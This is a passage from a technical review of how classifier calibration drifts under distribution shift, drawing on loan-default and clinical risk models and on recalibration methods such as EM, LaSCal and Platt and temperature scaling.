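Sampling noise can also explain why unmodified TabPFN shows no clear increase in ECE on the real data. Its ECE fell from 0.097 to 0.083 with the period number and rose from 0.095 to 0.106 without it, and the direction of such small changes could be due to chance.

TabPFN may also have made less confident predictions than the trees. With the period number, its accuracy on the real data fell by 11 points, almost as much as CatBoost's, but its ECE did not rise. Either it became less confident on the later cases or it had been underconfident before. It is pre-trained to average over many possible explanations of a dataset, which should keep its predictions moderate when there are few training cases.

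The comparison between classifiers on the later data is more reliable, because all of them were tested on the same cases. Unmodified TabPFN had an ECE of 0.083 on that data, compared with 0.133 to 0.161 for the boosted trees. But Helli and colleagues tuned the trees for AUC, which doesn't measure calibration, and allowed up to 4,000 boosting rounds for CatBoost and XGBoost. Tuning for log loss might have narrowed the gap. The results are also for TabPFN as it was in 2024, and newer versions have since appeared.

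### One loan model over nine years

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used data on 1.35 million loans, a fifth of which ended in default. They trained XGBoost on loans issued before 2010 and tested it separately on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. The model had ten inputs, including income, debt and credit score.

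The paper compared three ways of updating the model with leaving it unchanged. Yearly recalibration applied isotonic regression to the previous year's loans. Yearly retraining used the previous three years. The third policy updated the model only when the inputs had changed enough, which led to one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. The table gives averages over the nine years. The last column is the sum of the average year-to-year change in AUC, in either direction, and the average change in ECE.

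| Policy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Year-to-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 |

The unchanged model's ECE averaged 0.035 over up to nine years without updates, but it was much higher in some years. Rahman and Tabassum set an alarm threshold at the 80th percentile of the model's nine yearly ECEs, which they report as 0.094. At least two years must therefore have had an ECE of at least 0.094, and two such years would account for more than half of the sum of the nine yearly ECEs.

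The low average is also partly due to the model's weak discrimination. Its AUC was 0.61, so most of its predictions must have been fairly close to the average default rate and could not be far wrong unless that rate changed.

All the loans from before 2010 went into training, so there is no starting error to compare with the unchanged model's average ECE of 0.035. The retrained model's ECE is a rough substitute. It was 0.025 even with recent training data, so the unchanged model's age explains perhaps 0.010 of its average error.

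Yearly recalibration reduced the average ECE almost as much as retraining did, but made the ECE vary more from year to year. Recalibration barely affects the ranking of borrowers, so the AUC should vary about as much as it did without updates. Nearly all of the increase in the last column, from 0.032 to 0.042, must therefore come from larger swings in the ECE. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that isotonic regression overreacted to short-term noise. Another possibility is that a correction fitted to one year's default rate was wrong for the next.

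More updates did not always help. A variant of the drift-triggered policy with one fewer recalibration had a lower average ECE (0.026 instead of 0.032) and the same AUC to three decimal places.

These differences in stability are tentative because the data cover only nine years from a single lender's market. The 95% intervals for the year-to-year changes overlap, and the interval for the unchanged model, 0.033 to 0.078, does not include the estimate of 0.032. Rahman and Tabassum calculated the intervals by drawing years at random, which puts years that were far apart next to each other.

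The study also assumes that the outcomes of one year's loans are known in time to update the model for the next. A real lender would not have all of these outcomes in time, because borrowers can default long after a loan begins. The assumption does not affect the unchanged model's predictions, but it makes yearly recalibration and retraining look better than they would be in practice.

### Input changes that leave accuracy intact

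The drift-triggered policy uses changes in the inputs as a warning. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) show that such warnings can often be false alarms. They tested detectors on 14 datasets, using newer versions of TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL. On seven of the datasets, the shift reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points or increased it.

One standard detector, which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution, flagged nearly every batch of shifted cases in five of those seven datasets. It was set to flag only 5% of unshifted batches. The inputs really had changed, but the change did little harm to accuracy.

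| Dataset | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adult (income) | +9.4 |
| Diabetes (readmission) | +2.3 |
| Credit default | −2.8 |
| Folktables (income) | −3.1 |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues call these shifts benign, but they judge harm by accuracy. On the Adult data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points. If the network was calibrated before the shift and its mean confidence stayed the same, it is now underconfident by 9.4 points, a substantial calibration error. If its mean confidence rose by the same amount, it could still be calibrated. The published accuracy figures do not show which happened.

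Nguyen and colleagues also tested the modified TabPFN from 2024 on their 14 datasets. It did not close the gap in accuracy between unshifted and shifted data, and it made results measurably worse on three datasets. All three consisted of images that another network had converted into columns of numbers, a setting very different from the gradual change over time that the modified version was designed for. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether its low ECE on later tabular data would hold on other datasets.

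## Clinical risk models followed over years and between hospitals

Hospitals record the same outcomes year after year, so researchers can train a model on patients from one period and compare its predictions with what happened to later patients. Many of these studies are large enough to show whether predictions became too high or too extreme, which the ECE alone can't show. Other studies test a model at hospitals that didn't supply its training data.

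### Seven models on American veterans

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained the models, which included logistic regressions, a random forest and a neural network, on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years without updating them.

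The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became too high. This overprediction grew over the years for the regressions and stayed small and stable for the forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues also checked calibration at different levels of predicted risk. The forest and the neural network stayed calibrated over ranges that included more of the admissions than the regressions' ranges did.

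To find out why, the researchers compared the changes in calibration with changes in the patients. They found a strong link between the growing overprediction and the rate of kidney injury, which fell from 7.7% to 6.2% according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. If this had been pure label shift, the log-odds of every prediction would have needed to fall by 0.23, so a prediction of 20% should have been 16.5%. Without this correction, the average prediction from a model with an AUC of about 0.75 would have been roughly a fifth too high.

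Every model needs the same correction under label shift, so the falling rate can't explain why the regressions drifted further than the forest. Davis and colleagues link that difference to changes in how strongly the inputs were associated with kidney injury. Over the same years, patients became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and the use of various medicines increased. Suppose doctors in 2003 gave a drug mainly to very sick patients and later prescribed it widely. A logistic regression without interactions adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone who takes the drug, so it overestimates the risk of the new, healthier users. A forest may have learned to associate the drug with higher risk only in patients with other signs of illness.

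The links are correlations across nine yearly results. The injury rate fell steadily, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same period would also correlate with the overprediction.

The group's second study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), predicted death within 30 days of admission. It again compared seven methods on data from veterans' hospitals, training on data from 2006 and testing on data from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination remained stable for all the models. Calibration remained stable only for the neural network, though it declined less for the random forest and a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) than for the other regressions.

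This time the researchers linked the drift to a changing mix of patients, not to the death rate or to changed associations between inputs and deaths. In theory, a model that has learned the true risks stays calibrated when the mix of patients changes. The drift therefore suggests that the neural network had captured something about the risks, such as an interaction, that most of the regressions had missed. But the penalised regression presumably used the same kind of weighted sum as the ordinary one, so flexibility can't be the whole explanation.

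*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis covering both the mortality and kidney injury studies, links increasing overprediction "by all models" to falling event rates. But the published mortality study rules out the event rate as the source of the drift and describes the neural network as stable. They may differ because the thesis statement mainly reflects the kidney injury results.

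Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its calibration deteriorates quickly, instead of only at fixed intervals. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023, using a monitoring procedure to trigger updates, which came at irregular intervals. The mortality model needed two recalibrations, in 2014 and 2018. The pneumonia model needed four and the readmission model six, including two each in 2020. The procedure aimed to keep the models calibrated across the whole patient population, which doesn't guarantee calibration within each group of patients.

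### EuroSCORE over a decade

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data on 19,030 patients from 132 centres in eight countries, collected in the last months of 1995, according to Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*. Surgeons kept using it long afterwards. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

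| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted ÷ observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed that the model was predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

Mortality fell while the average prediction rose, which narrows down the type of shift. Under label shift, a fall in mortality would lower the average prediction of any model that predicts higher risk for patients who die than for those who survive. Under covariate shift, a model that equalled the true risk would have an average prediction equal to the death rate, however the patients changed. The most natural explanation is concept shift, in which patients with the same recorded inputs became less likely to die.

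In *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) describe the same pattern of mortality falling continuously while patients became higher-risk. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have caused both trends by saving more patients and making surgeons more willing to operate on frail ones.

The change also differed between risk factors. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weights of the risk factors vary over time. The weights for an urgent operation and for a hole in the wall between the heart's lower chambers after a heart attack stayed relatively stable. Poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed. Lowering every prediction by the same amount in log-odds would therefore correct the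 average but leave predicted risks too high for patients with either of these last two factors and too low for others.

#### The replacement model

EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2011. In *Is the EuroSCORE II reliable to estimate operative mortality among octogenarians?*, which covers 7,161 patients, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.77 for the old model and 1.10 for the new one. The old model did worse for patients aged 80 or over, with a ratio of 0.62 compared with 0.82 for younger patients. A growing share of elderly patients may have added to EuroSCORE's decline, because it can worsen the overall ratio even if nobody's risk changes.

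The new model had a ratio of 1.10 in both age groups. However, a goodness-of-fit test, which compares observed and expected deaths at several levels of risk, strongly rejected the model for the older patients (p < 0.0001) but did not reject it for the younger ones (p = 0.13). The model's errors for the older patients must have varied with predicted risk, which the overall ratio does not show.

*Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* tested the original EuroSCORE and EuroSCORE II on 2,296 patients at one Dutch centre, of whom 2.4% died. The median prediction was 10.7% for the logistic version of the original model and 1.6% for EuroSCORE II, and the researchers concluded that EuroSCORE II underestimated mortality. The median doesn't support that conclusion, because calibration requires the mean prediction to match the death rate, and a few very high-risk patients can raise the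 mean above the median. If nine patients have a risk of 1% and one has a risk of 15%, the median is 1% but the expected death rate is 2.4%. The original model did overestimate mortality, since its published quartiles imply a mean prediction of at least 7.6%.

### Five classifiers on British heart operations

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared four standard classifiers and a neural network on newer British data. They used the inputs of EuroSCORE II, training the models on 157,196 operations from 2012 to 2016 and testing them on 69,891 from 2017 to early 2019. Overall mortality was 2.76%.

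All the models got worse over time on at least three of five measures: AUC, F1 score, net benefit (the value of the resulting treatment decisions), ECE and Brier score. Each model's overall score was the geometric mean of AUC, F1 score, net benefit, 1 − ECE and 1 − Brier score. XGBoost scored 0.728, the random forest scored 0.727, and EuroSCORE II scored lowest.

This composite barely reflects calibration when deaths are rare. A model that predicted twice every patient's actual risk would have an ECE of about 0.028 and would lose 0.004 of a composite score of 0.728 through that term. A fall in the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.25 would lower the composite by four times as much. The F1 score depends on a decision threshold and does not measure calibration, so the models' order on the composite can't establish which had the most reliable probabilities. A reviewer similarly objected that the five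 measures assess different things and that their average is hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues replied that a single number makes it easier to choose between models that each do best on a different measure.

The published 95% interval for XGBoost runs from 0.728 to 0.729, which is implausibly narrow for a test set with roughly 1,900 deaths. It probably describes the average of the researchers' 1,000 bootstrap samples, which becomes more precise as they draw more samples from the same patients. XGBoost's lead of 0.001 over the forest is therefore too small to mean anything.

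Dong and colleagues found that sharp changes in the importance of the inputs coincided with drops in performance, for example between October and December 2017. They measured importance by retraining the best model on each month's data. The 27-month test period averaged only about 70 deaths a month, so some of the apparent changes in importance are probably due to chance.

 

The earlier paper *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* also found that every model had some calibration drift and that tree ensembles were the most accurate. It used over 220,000 patients from a large national database, apparently the same one as the later study, so it does not independently confirm those findings.

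### When the level drifts but the slope holds

Associations between individual risk factors and an outcome can change without making a model's predictions too extreme. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined data from 2010 to 2020 in a Polish intensive care registry. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between eras. When the researchers tested a model on later patients, its calibration slope stayed near 1 and only the intercept changed. They suggest that the changes in the associations partly cancelled out, as would happen if one risk factor became more dangerous and another less so.

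The researchers call a change in the overall level of risk "level drift" and a change in the weights "structural drift". A new intercept can correct level drift but not structural drift. The calibration slope can be near 1 even when some weights are no longer right, because errors for different kinds of patient can cancel out at each level of predicted risk.

*Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* found a similar pattern in models that predict death after coronary procedures. In a later group of patients, logistic regression and the ensemble models kept calibration slopes close to 1 but mildly overpredicted deaths because fewer patients died. Naive Bayes and a single decision tree were less stable. For deaths in hospital, Brier scores improved from 0.032–0.045 in the first test group to 0.026–0.031 in the later one, even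 though several models had begun to overpredict; a low Brier score is easier to achieve when deaths are rarer.

Calibration can also drift without making decisions worse. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no significant change in AUC over the years, but calibration shifted in the delirium and sepsis models. Its analysis of the resulting treatment decisions found that these shifts did not affect the models' clinical usefulness.

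### Moving to another hospital

A new hospital can differ from the old one in patients, treatments and instruments at once. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives an example from 17 centres that treat ovarian tumours. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. Under pure label shift, patient features that correctly predict a 50% risk at the cancer centres should predict a 24% risk at the others. Pure label shift also leaves the AUC unchanged, but the diagnostic models ranked patients somewhat better at the cancer centres, so the shift was probably not pure.

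The same paper describes a model for predicting death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The last column gives the range that should contain a new group's result 95% of the time.

| Measure | Pooled result | Expected range for a new group |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed ÷ expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

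A hospital adopting this model could be fairly sure that the model's predictions would be too extreme, because the whole range for the calibration slope lies below 1. It could not know whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few, and validating the model at a single hospital would not have shown that uncertainty.

#### A forest with a good ranking and a slope of 0.304

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports one of the lowest calibration slopes for a random forest. The model predicts whether thyroid cancer will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. At an outside hospital, its AUC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and its ratio of observed to expected events was 0.613. With that slope, a tenfold difference in predicted odds between two patients corresponds to only a twofold difference in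 their actual odds.

The slope of 0.304 may exaggerate the forest's miscalibration. If the log-odds of the predictions were normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes, that slope and an AUC of 0.90 would imply that the classes' average log-odds differ by 10.8, about the distance between predictions of 0.5% and 99.5%. Averaging many trees rarely gives typical predictions that extreme unless many are exactly 0 or 1. Those predictions have infinite log-odds, so the analyst would have had to move them inwards, and the slope would depend on how far. That adjustment has almost no effect on the ratio of observed to predicted events, 0.613, so the finding that the forest predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred is more secure.

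### Why forests win some comparisons and lose others

Forests did better than most regressions in the veterans' studies, but logistic regression did better in several other comparisons. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression had slopes of about 1 on later patients, while forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. It also cites a study by Lynam and colleagues in which a forest had a slope of 1.412. The review attributes that result to overfitting, but a slope above 1 means the predictions were not extreme enough, and overfitting usually makes them too extreme.

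The choice of measure may explain much of the conflict. The calibration slope does not detect a uniform overestimate, and Davis and colleagues found mainly overestimates. The next table compares two invented models. The regression's log-odds are all 0.5 too high, which leaves its slope at exactly 1. The forest has a slope of 0.9 and is correctly calibrated where it predicts 8%.

| Prediction | Correct risk, regression with slope 1 | Correct risk, forest with slope 0.9 |
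|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 8% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| 40% | 28.8% | 35.2% |

The regression has the better slope, but its probabilities are worse at every level shown. Logistic regression could therefore have the best slopes in the readmission study and still overpredict as it did in the veterans' hospitals.

Sample size is another plausible reason. A year of nationwide admissions gives a forest enough cases to estimate risks within its leaves, whereas a forest with deep trees and few patients tends to be overconfident. The British surgical data fit this explanation, since the training set included about 4,300 deaths and tree ensembles ranked highest, although that ranking hardly measures calibration. Forests also differ in depth and number of trees, so a tuned forest in one study and a default one in another are almost different methods.

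Regularisation explains part of the contrast within the veterans' data. For mortality, the regression with an L2 penalty drifted about as little as the forest. One possible reason is that the penalty spreads weight over correlated inputs. If two blood tests usually rise and fall together, an ordinary regression might give them weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and a penalised one 0.5 and 0.5. The two models' predictions agree as long as the tests move together. If a new group of patients has only the first test raised by one unit, the ordinary regression adds 1.5 to the log-odds and the penalised one adds 0.5. With a very large sample, the penalty should matter mainly for rare or strongly correlated inputs.

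Calibration also depends on the type of shift. The penalised regression had an advantage for mortality, where the mix of patients changed, but Davis and colleagues report no such advantage for kidney injury, where the effects of the inputs changed. Moving a model between hospitals can also introduce differences in measurement, which distort the inputs of any classifier.

The veterans' studies are therefore good evidence that a random forest's calibration can drift more slowly than an ordinary regression's within one large health system, but weak evidence about how either would do at an unfamiliar hospital. Few studies could settle that question, partly because many researchers never check calibration. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that studies of machine learning models for kidney injury seldom reported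 it.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model in clinical use can also alter the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment. If their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, about 20 patients will have the complication, and the model will appear to overpredict by 20 percentage points.

Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower the prediction to 20%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they would then stop treating this group, and its risk would return to 40%. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Using a model may also lead staff to measure its inputs more carefully, which changes the predictions.

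This feedback can't explain the drift in the veterans' hospitals, because the researchers built those models years later from stored records and no doctor had acted on their predictions. It could have contributed to EuroSCORE's overprediction, since surgeons knew their patients' scores and may have taken extra care with the riskiest. Researchers can't separate that effect from general improvements in surgery using mortality figures alone. They would need comparable patients whose doctors did not see the prediction, or a model that includes the treatment as an input and predicts the risk with and without it.

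## What recalibration can restore, and what information it needs

A recalibration function fitted to source data can remove errors that existed before a shift. Correcting errors caused by the shift requires information about the target data, such as its event rate, a sample of its inputs or some of its labels. Any method that does not use target labels also requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. If the correction works, that is some evidence that the assumption held, although the method may only have removed errors that existed before the shift.

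### With only the new event rate

Banks often have a forecast of the overall default rate before anyone in a new portfolio has defaulted. In Tasche's constructed example, where the rate rises from 1% to 5%, several ways of adjusting the default probabilities fit the forecast. The table compares four of them. Each AUC is the value implied by the adjusted probabilities, since the target data have no labels.

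| Adjustment | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all probabilities by one factor, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Odds correction for label shift | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Add a constant to the log-odds that makes the average 5% | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Choose a slope and intercept that give 5% and keep the source AUC | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |

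The square root is a proxy for the capital that international banking rules require a lender to hold. Required capital tends to rise quickly with default probability when that probability is low and more slowly when it is high, so it depends on how the risk is spread across borrowers. Two borrowers with a 5% risk each have an average square root of 0.22, but a borrower with no risk and one with a 10% risk average 0.16. The last adjustment in the table gives a figure 35% higher than the third, although both predict the same number of defaults.

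Tasche favours methods that keep the AUC unchanged because they are less likely to understate the capital requirement. This makes them conservative but not necessarily accurate. The target scores in the example are much more spread out than the source scores, and a more varied population is usually easier to rank. Without labels, the bank can't tell whether its grades now separate borrowers better.

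### With unlabelled cases, under label shift

Under label shift, one can also estimate the new event rate if the classifier's inputs are available for the target cases. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Iqbal and colleagues used on texts, does this by alternately correcting the predictions and averaging them.

In the blood marker example, a classifier trained when 20% of patients were ill predicts a risk of 69% after a high reading and 2.7% after a low one. The disease then becomes rarer, and only 14% of new patients have a high reading. EM starts from the old frequency of 20%, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and their average is

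0.14 × 0.692 + 0.86 × 0.027 = 0.120

The next round therefore uses 12% as the estimated share of patients who are ill. This lowers the estimated odds of illness from 0.25 to 0.137, so EM multiplies the odds of every original prediction by 0.137/0.25, or 0.55.

| Round | Assumed share ill | Risk after a high reading | Risk after a low reading | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
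| 2 | 12.0% | 55% | 1.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 47% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 42% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Limit | 5.0% | 32% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

After ten rounds the estimate is 5.2%, close to the true 5%. The first round's estimate, 12%, would be the correct event rate under covariate shift, where the old predictions still hold. The later rounds move the estimate toward the rate that is correct under label shift.

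A simpler method reaches the same answer in one step. If a share s of target cases is flagged, and the source data show that the classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, the new event rate is

(s − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%

This method uses only the flags, so it does not need calibrated probabilities. EM does need them, because it averages the probabilities in every round. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a compromise that updates one case at a time and counts only the most probable class, so it depends less on the exact probabilities.

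Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal*, use label shift to estimate the calibration error itself without target labels. For each bin of predictions, they estimate the event's frequency on the target data as

(new event rate / old event rate) × (share of source cases that are positive and in the bin) / (share of target cases in the bin)

In the marker example, 18% of source patients were ill and had a high reading, so the estimate for high readings is 0.25 × 0.18/0.14, or 32%. LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated error over all bins. In its developers' tests on images and product reviews, it did as well as or better than the alternatives.

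However, temperature scaling is poorly suited to label shift with two classes. It never moves a prediction across 50%, so no temperature can turn 69% into 32%. When a disease becomes rarer, predictions for both low and high readings should fall, with 2.7% becoming 0.6%, for example, but a temperature that lowers one group raises the other. Temperature scaling also leaves the predicted classes, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, even though some of those classes should change.

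### With unlabelled cases, under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the source labels are still correct for their inputs, but the source data contain a different mix of cases from the target data. Analysts can correct the mix by weighting each source case by the frequency of its inputs in the target data divided by their frequency in the source data. They usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives a source case a 75% chance of coming from the target data, the weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

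Two methods from 2020 use such weights to recalibrate classifiers. Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift (CPCS) minimises an upper bound on the target calibration error. Transferable Calibration (TransCal) minimises a weighted estimate of the error itself, and this estimate is designed to have less bias and variance.

Weighting can repair the earlier example in which a calibrated score of 0.7 covered two equally large groups with risks of 0.9 and 0.5. When the lower-risk group grows to 90% of the cases, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the weighted frequency at that score is

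(0.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.54

This is the correct frequency for the new mix, and finding it requires no target labels, but it is still wrong for each group.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, under covariate shift, minimising the source loss with exact weights is the same as minimising the target loss, as long as the source data cover the target inputs. In practice, the weights are harder to estimate when the inputs have changed more.

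### Three problems that are really one

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) considers three problems: calibrating a classifier for unlabelled data, estimating the event rate in those data and predicting the classifier's accuracy on them. It proves that an exact solution to any one would solve the other two.

The average of calibrated predictions equals the event rate. Conversely, if you can find the event rate in any set of cases, you can find it among all cases with the same score, and that rate is their calibrated probability. You can also calculate the event rate from a classifier's accuracy on the cases it flags and on those it doesn't. If it flags 100 of 1,000 cases and is right about 80% of those and 95% of the other 900, the data contain 80 positives it flagged and 45 it missed, or 125 in total.

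These results do not make recalibration easier, because they require a method that is exact on every subset of cases. Knowing the overall accuracy or event rate is not enough to achieve this. Afrin and Shihab construct two targets with the same event rate and score distribution, on which the same predictions have calibration errors of 0 and 0.5.

Moreo also compared existing methods for the three problems, adapting the methods for each problem to the other two. For the label-shift experiments, Moreo drew 100 test samples of 250 cases from each of ten tabular datasets, with event rates ranging from 0 to 100%. The classifiers were logistic regression, naive Bayes, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. The table gives the average squared calibration error over the ten datasets, multiplied by 100.

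| Classifier | Platt scaling on source labels | CPCS | LaSCal | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Neural network | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 9.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

EM's results for the first three classifiers are about as good as this test can measure, because with 250 cases and 15 bins even a perfectly calibrated classifier can score up to about 1.0 by chance. Unlabelled cases can therefore be enough to restore calibration when the shift is label shift and the classifier's probabilities are reasonable.

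EM can do badly when the classifier's probabilities are not reasonable, as with naive Bayes. On a dataset about yeast proteins, EM misjudged the event rate by an average of 51 percentage points and scored 35, compared with 11 for LaSCal. LaSCal also did better than EM on average for this classifier. Running LaSCal and then EM was worse overall than running EM alone, probably because EM is meant to take probabilities calibrated for the source data, and LaSCal has already adjusted them for the target.

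The experiments did not include random forests, support vector machines or boosted trees. EM should also work for these models if their probabilities are good on the source data. The benchmarks suggest that a tuned random forest is more likely to meet this condition than XGBoost with default settings.

### When the assumed shift is the wrong one

If the share of high marker readings fell to 14% through covariate shift instead, EM would still estimate an event rate of 5% and lower a correct prediction of 69% to 32%. Moreo's second set of experiments tested a similar situation. Language models classified reviews as positive or negative, and Moreo gradually replaced reviews from the source website with reviews from another. Half the reviews on every site were positive, so the class frequencies did not change. EM still estimated them less accurately than a simple average of the uncorrected predictions,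 which is the estimate EM produces after its first round.

TransCal was the best method for estimating frequencies on these reviews, although it had the worst average rank of 13 methods under label shift. Neither TransCal nor CPCS calibrated better overall than ordinary Platt scaling on source labels. They did help when the source was business reviews and the target was film reviews, where Platt scaling did worst.

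Afrin and Shihab separated the types of shift more cleanly in their audit of language models as graders. Each model stated the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and programming. These models are not tabular classifiers, but recalibration works the same way on any score. The researchers used the models' records to build artificial target data with known shifts. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

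| Change in the data | Platt scaling on source labels | Adjusted using unlabelled target data | Adjusted using the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Concept shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The adjustment was EM for label shift and weighting for the other rows. EM achieved about a third of the improvement possible with the true class frequencies. Weighting made a difference only under the strong covariate shift, which the researchers designed so that no Platt curve could fit all the scores. The best curve then depends on which scores are common. Under the mild shift, one curve fitted both datasets well enough.

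No adjustment helped under concept shift. In the experiment, the shift reversed the relation between scores and outcomes without changing the distribution of scores, so the unlabelled data contained no sign of the change.

In the main audit, each recalibration function was fitted to 24 answers from one task and tested on another, in 448 combinations. Weighting changed nothing because the second classifier separated the two tasks' questions almost perfectly, leaving no overlap from which to estimate useful weights. EM raised the Brier score from 0.362 with Platt scaling alone to 0.437, which suggests that the change between tasks was not label shift.

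### With a few target labels

The same audit shows how much a small number of target labels can help. The last column gives the share of combinations in which recalibration worsened the Brier score.

| Recalibration | Average Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling, source labels | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, source labels | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |
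| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |

Using sixteen target labels gave the best result, but temperature scaling on source labels had already achieved most of the improvement, lowering the score to 0.267. Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which was a problem in every task. Even with the best method, the models were little better than a constant prediction of 50%, which would score 0.25.

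Four larger models provide better evidence that target labels help, because their original score was 0.299. Platt scaling on source labels raised it to 0.317, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels lowered it to 0.181.

Detecting that a recalibration function has failed takes far more labels than reducing its error. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that rejects a recalibration function only when its error on the target data must exceed a chosen limit. In simulations with a limit of 0.10, the test detected none of the failures with 256 labels and 13% with 1,024. Analysts with few labels would therefore do better to use them to fit a correction than to test for failure.

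#### How many labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on how much the analyst has to learn from them. Under label shift, the analyst needs to estimate only the new event rate. If 5% of patients are ill, an estimate of that rate from 100 diagnoses has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Within one standard error either way, the calculated risk of illness after a high marker reading ranges from 21% to 41%. With 2,000 diagnoses, the range narrows to between 30% and 34%.

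Unlabelled readings can also be used to estimate the event rate. When the marker's error rates are known, about four readings provide as much information about the event rate as one diagnosis.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, by Sun, Song and Hero, compares two ways of using target labels under label shift. The first uses them to fit a new recalibration function, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. The second fits the function to plentiful source data and uses the target labels only to estimate the new class frequencies. The paper's bounds imply that reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as many target labels with the first approach, but only 100 times as many with the second.

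The second approach needs fewer labels because it assumes that P(X | Y) has not changed. If it has, more labels will make the estimated event rate more precise, but the corrected probabilities will still be wrong. An analyst who is unsure about the type of shift needs at least enough labels to fit a slope and an intercept. Rare events make this harder, since 1,000 labels at an event rate of 1% include only about ten positives.

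### With labels that keep arriving

In some applications, the outcome of each case becomes known soon after the prediction. A recalibration function can then keep changing with the data. Petej's package does this with a method called protected classification, which combines several fixed correcting functions. With two classes, each function changes the log-odds to

β × log-odds + α

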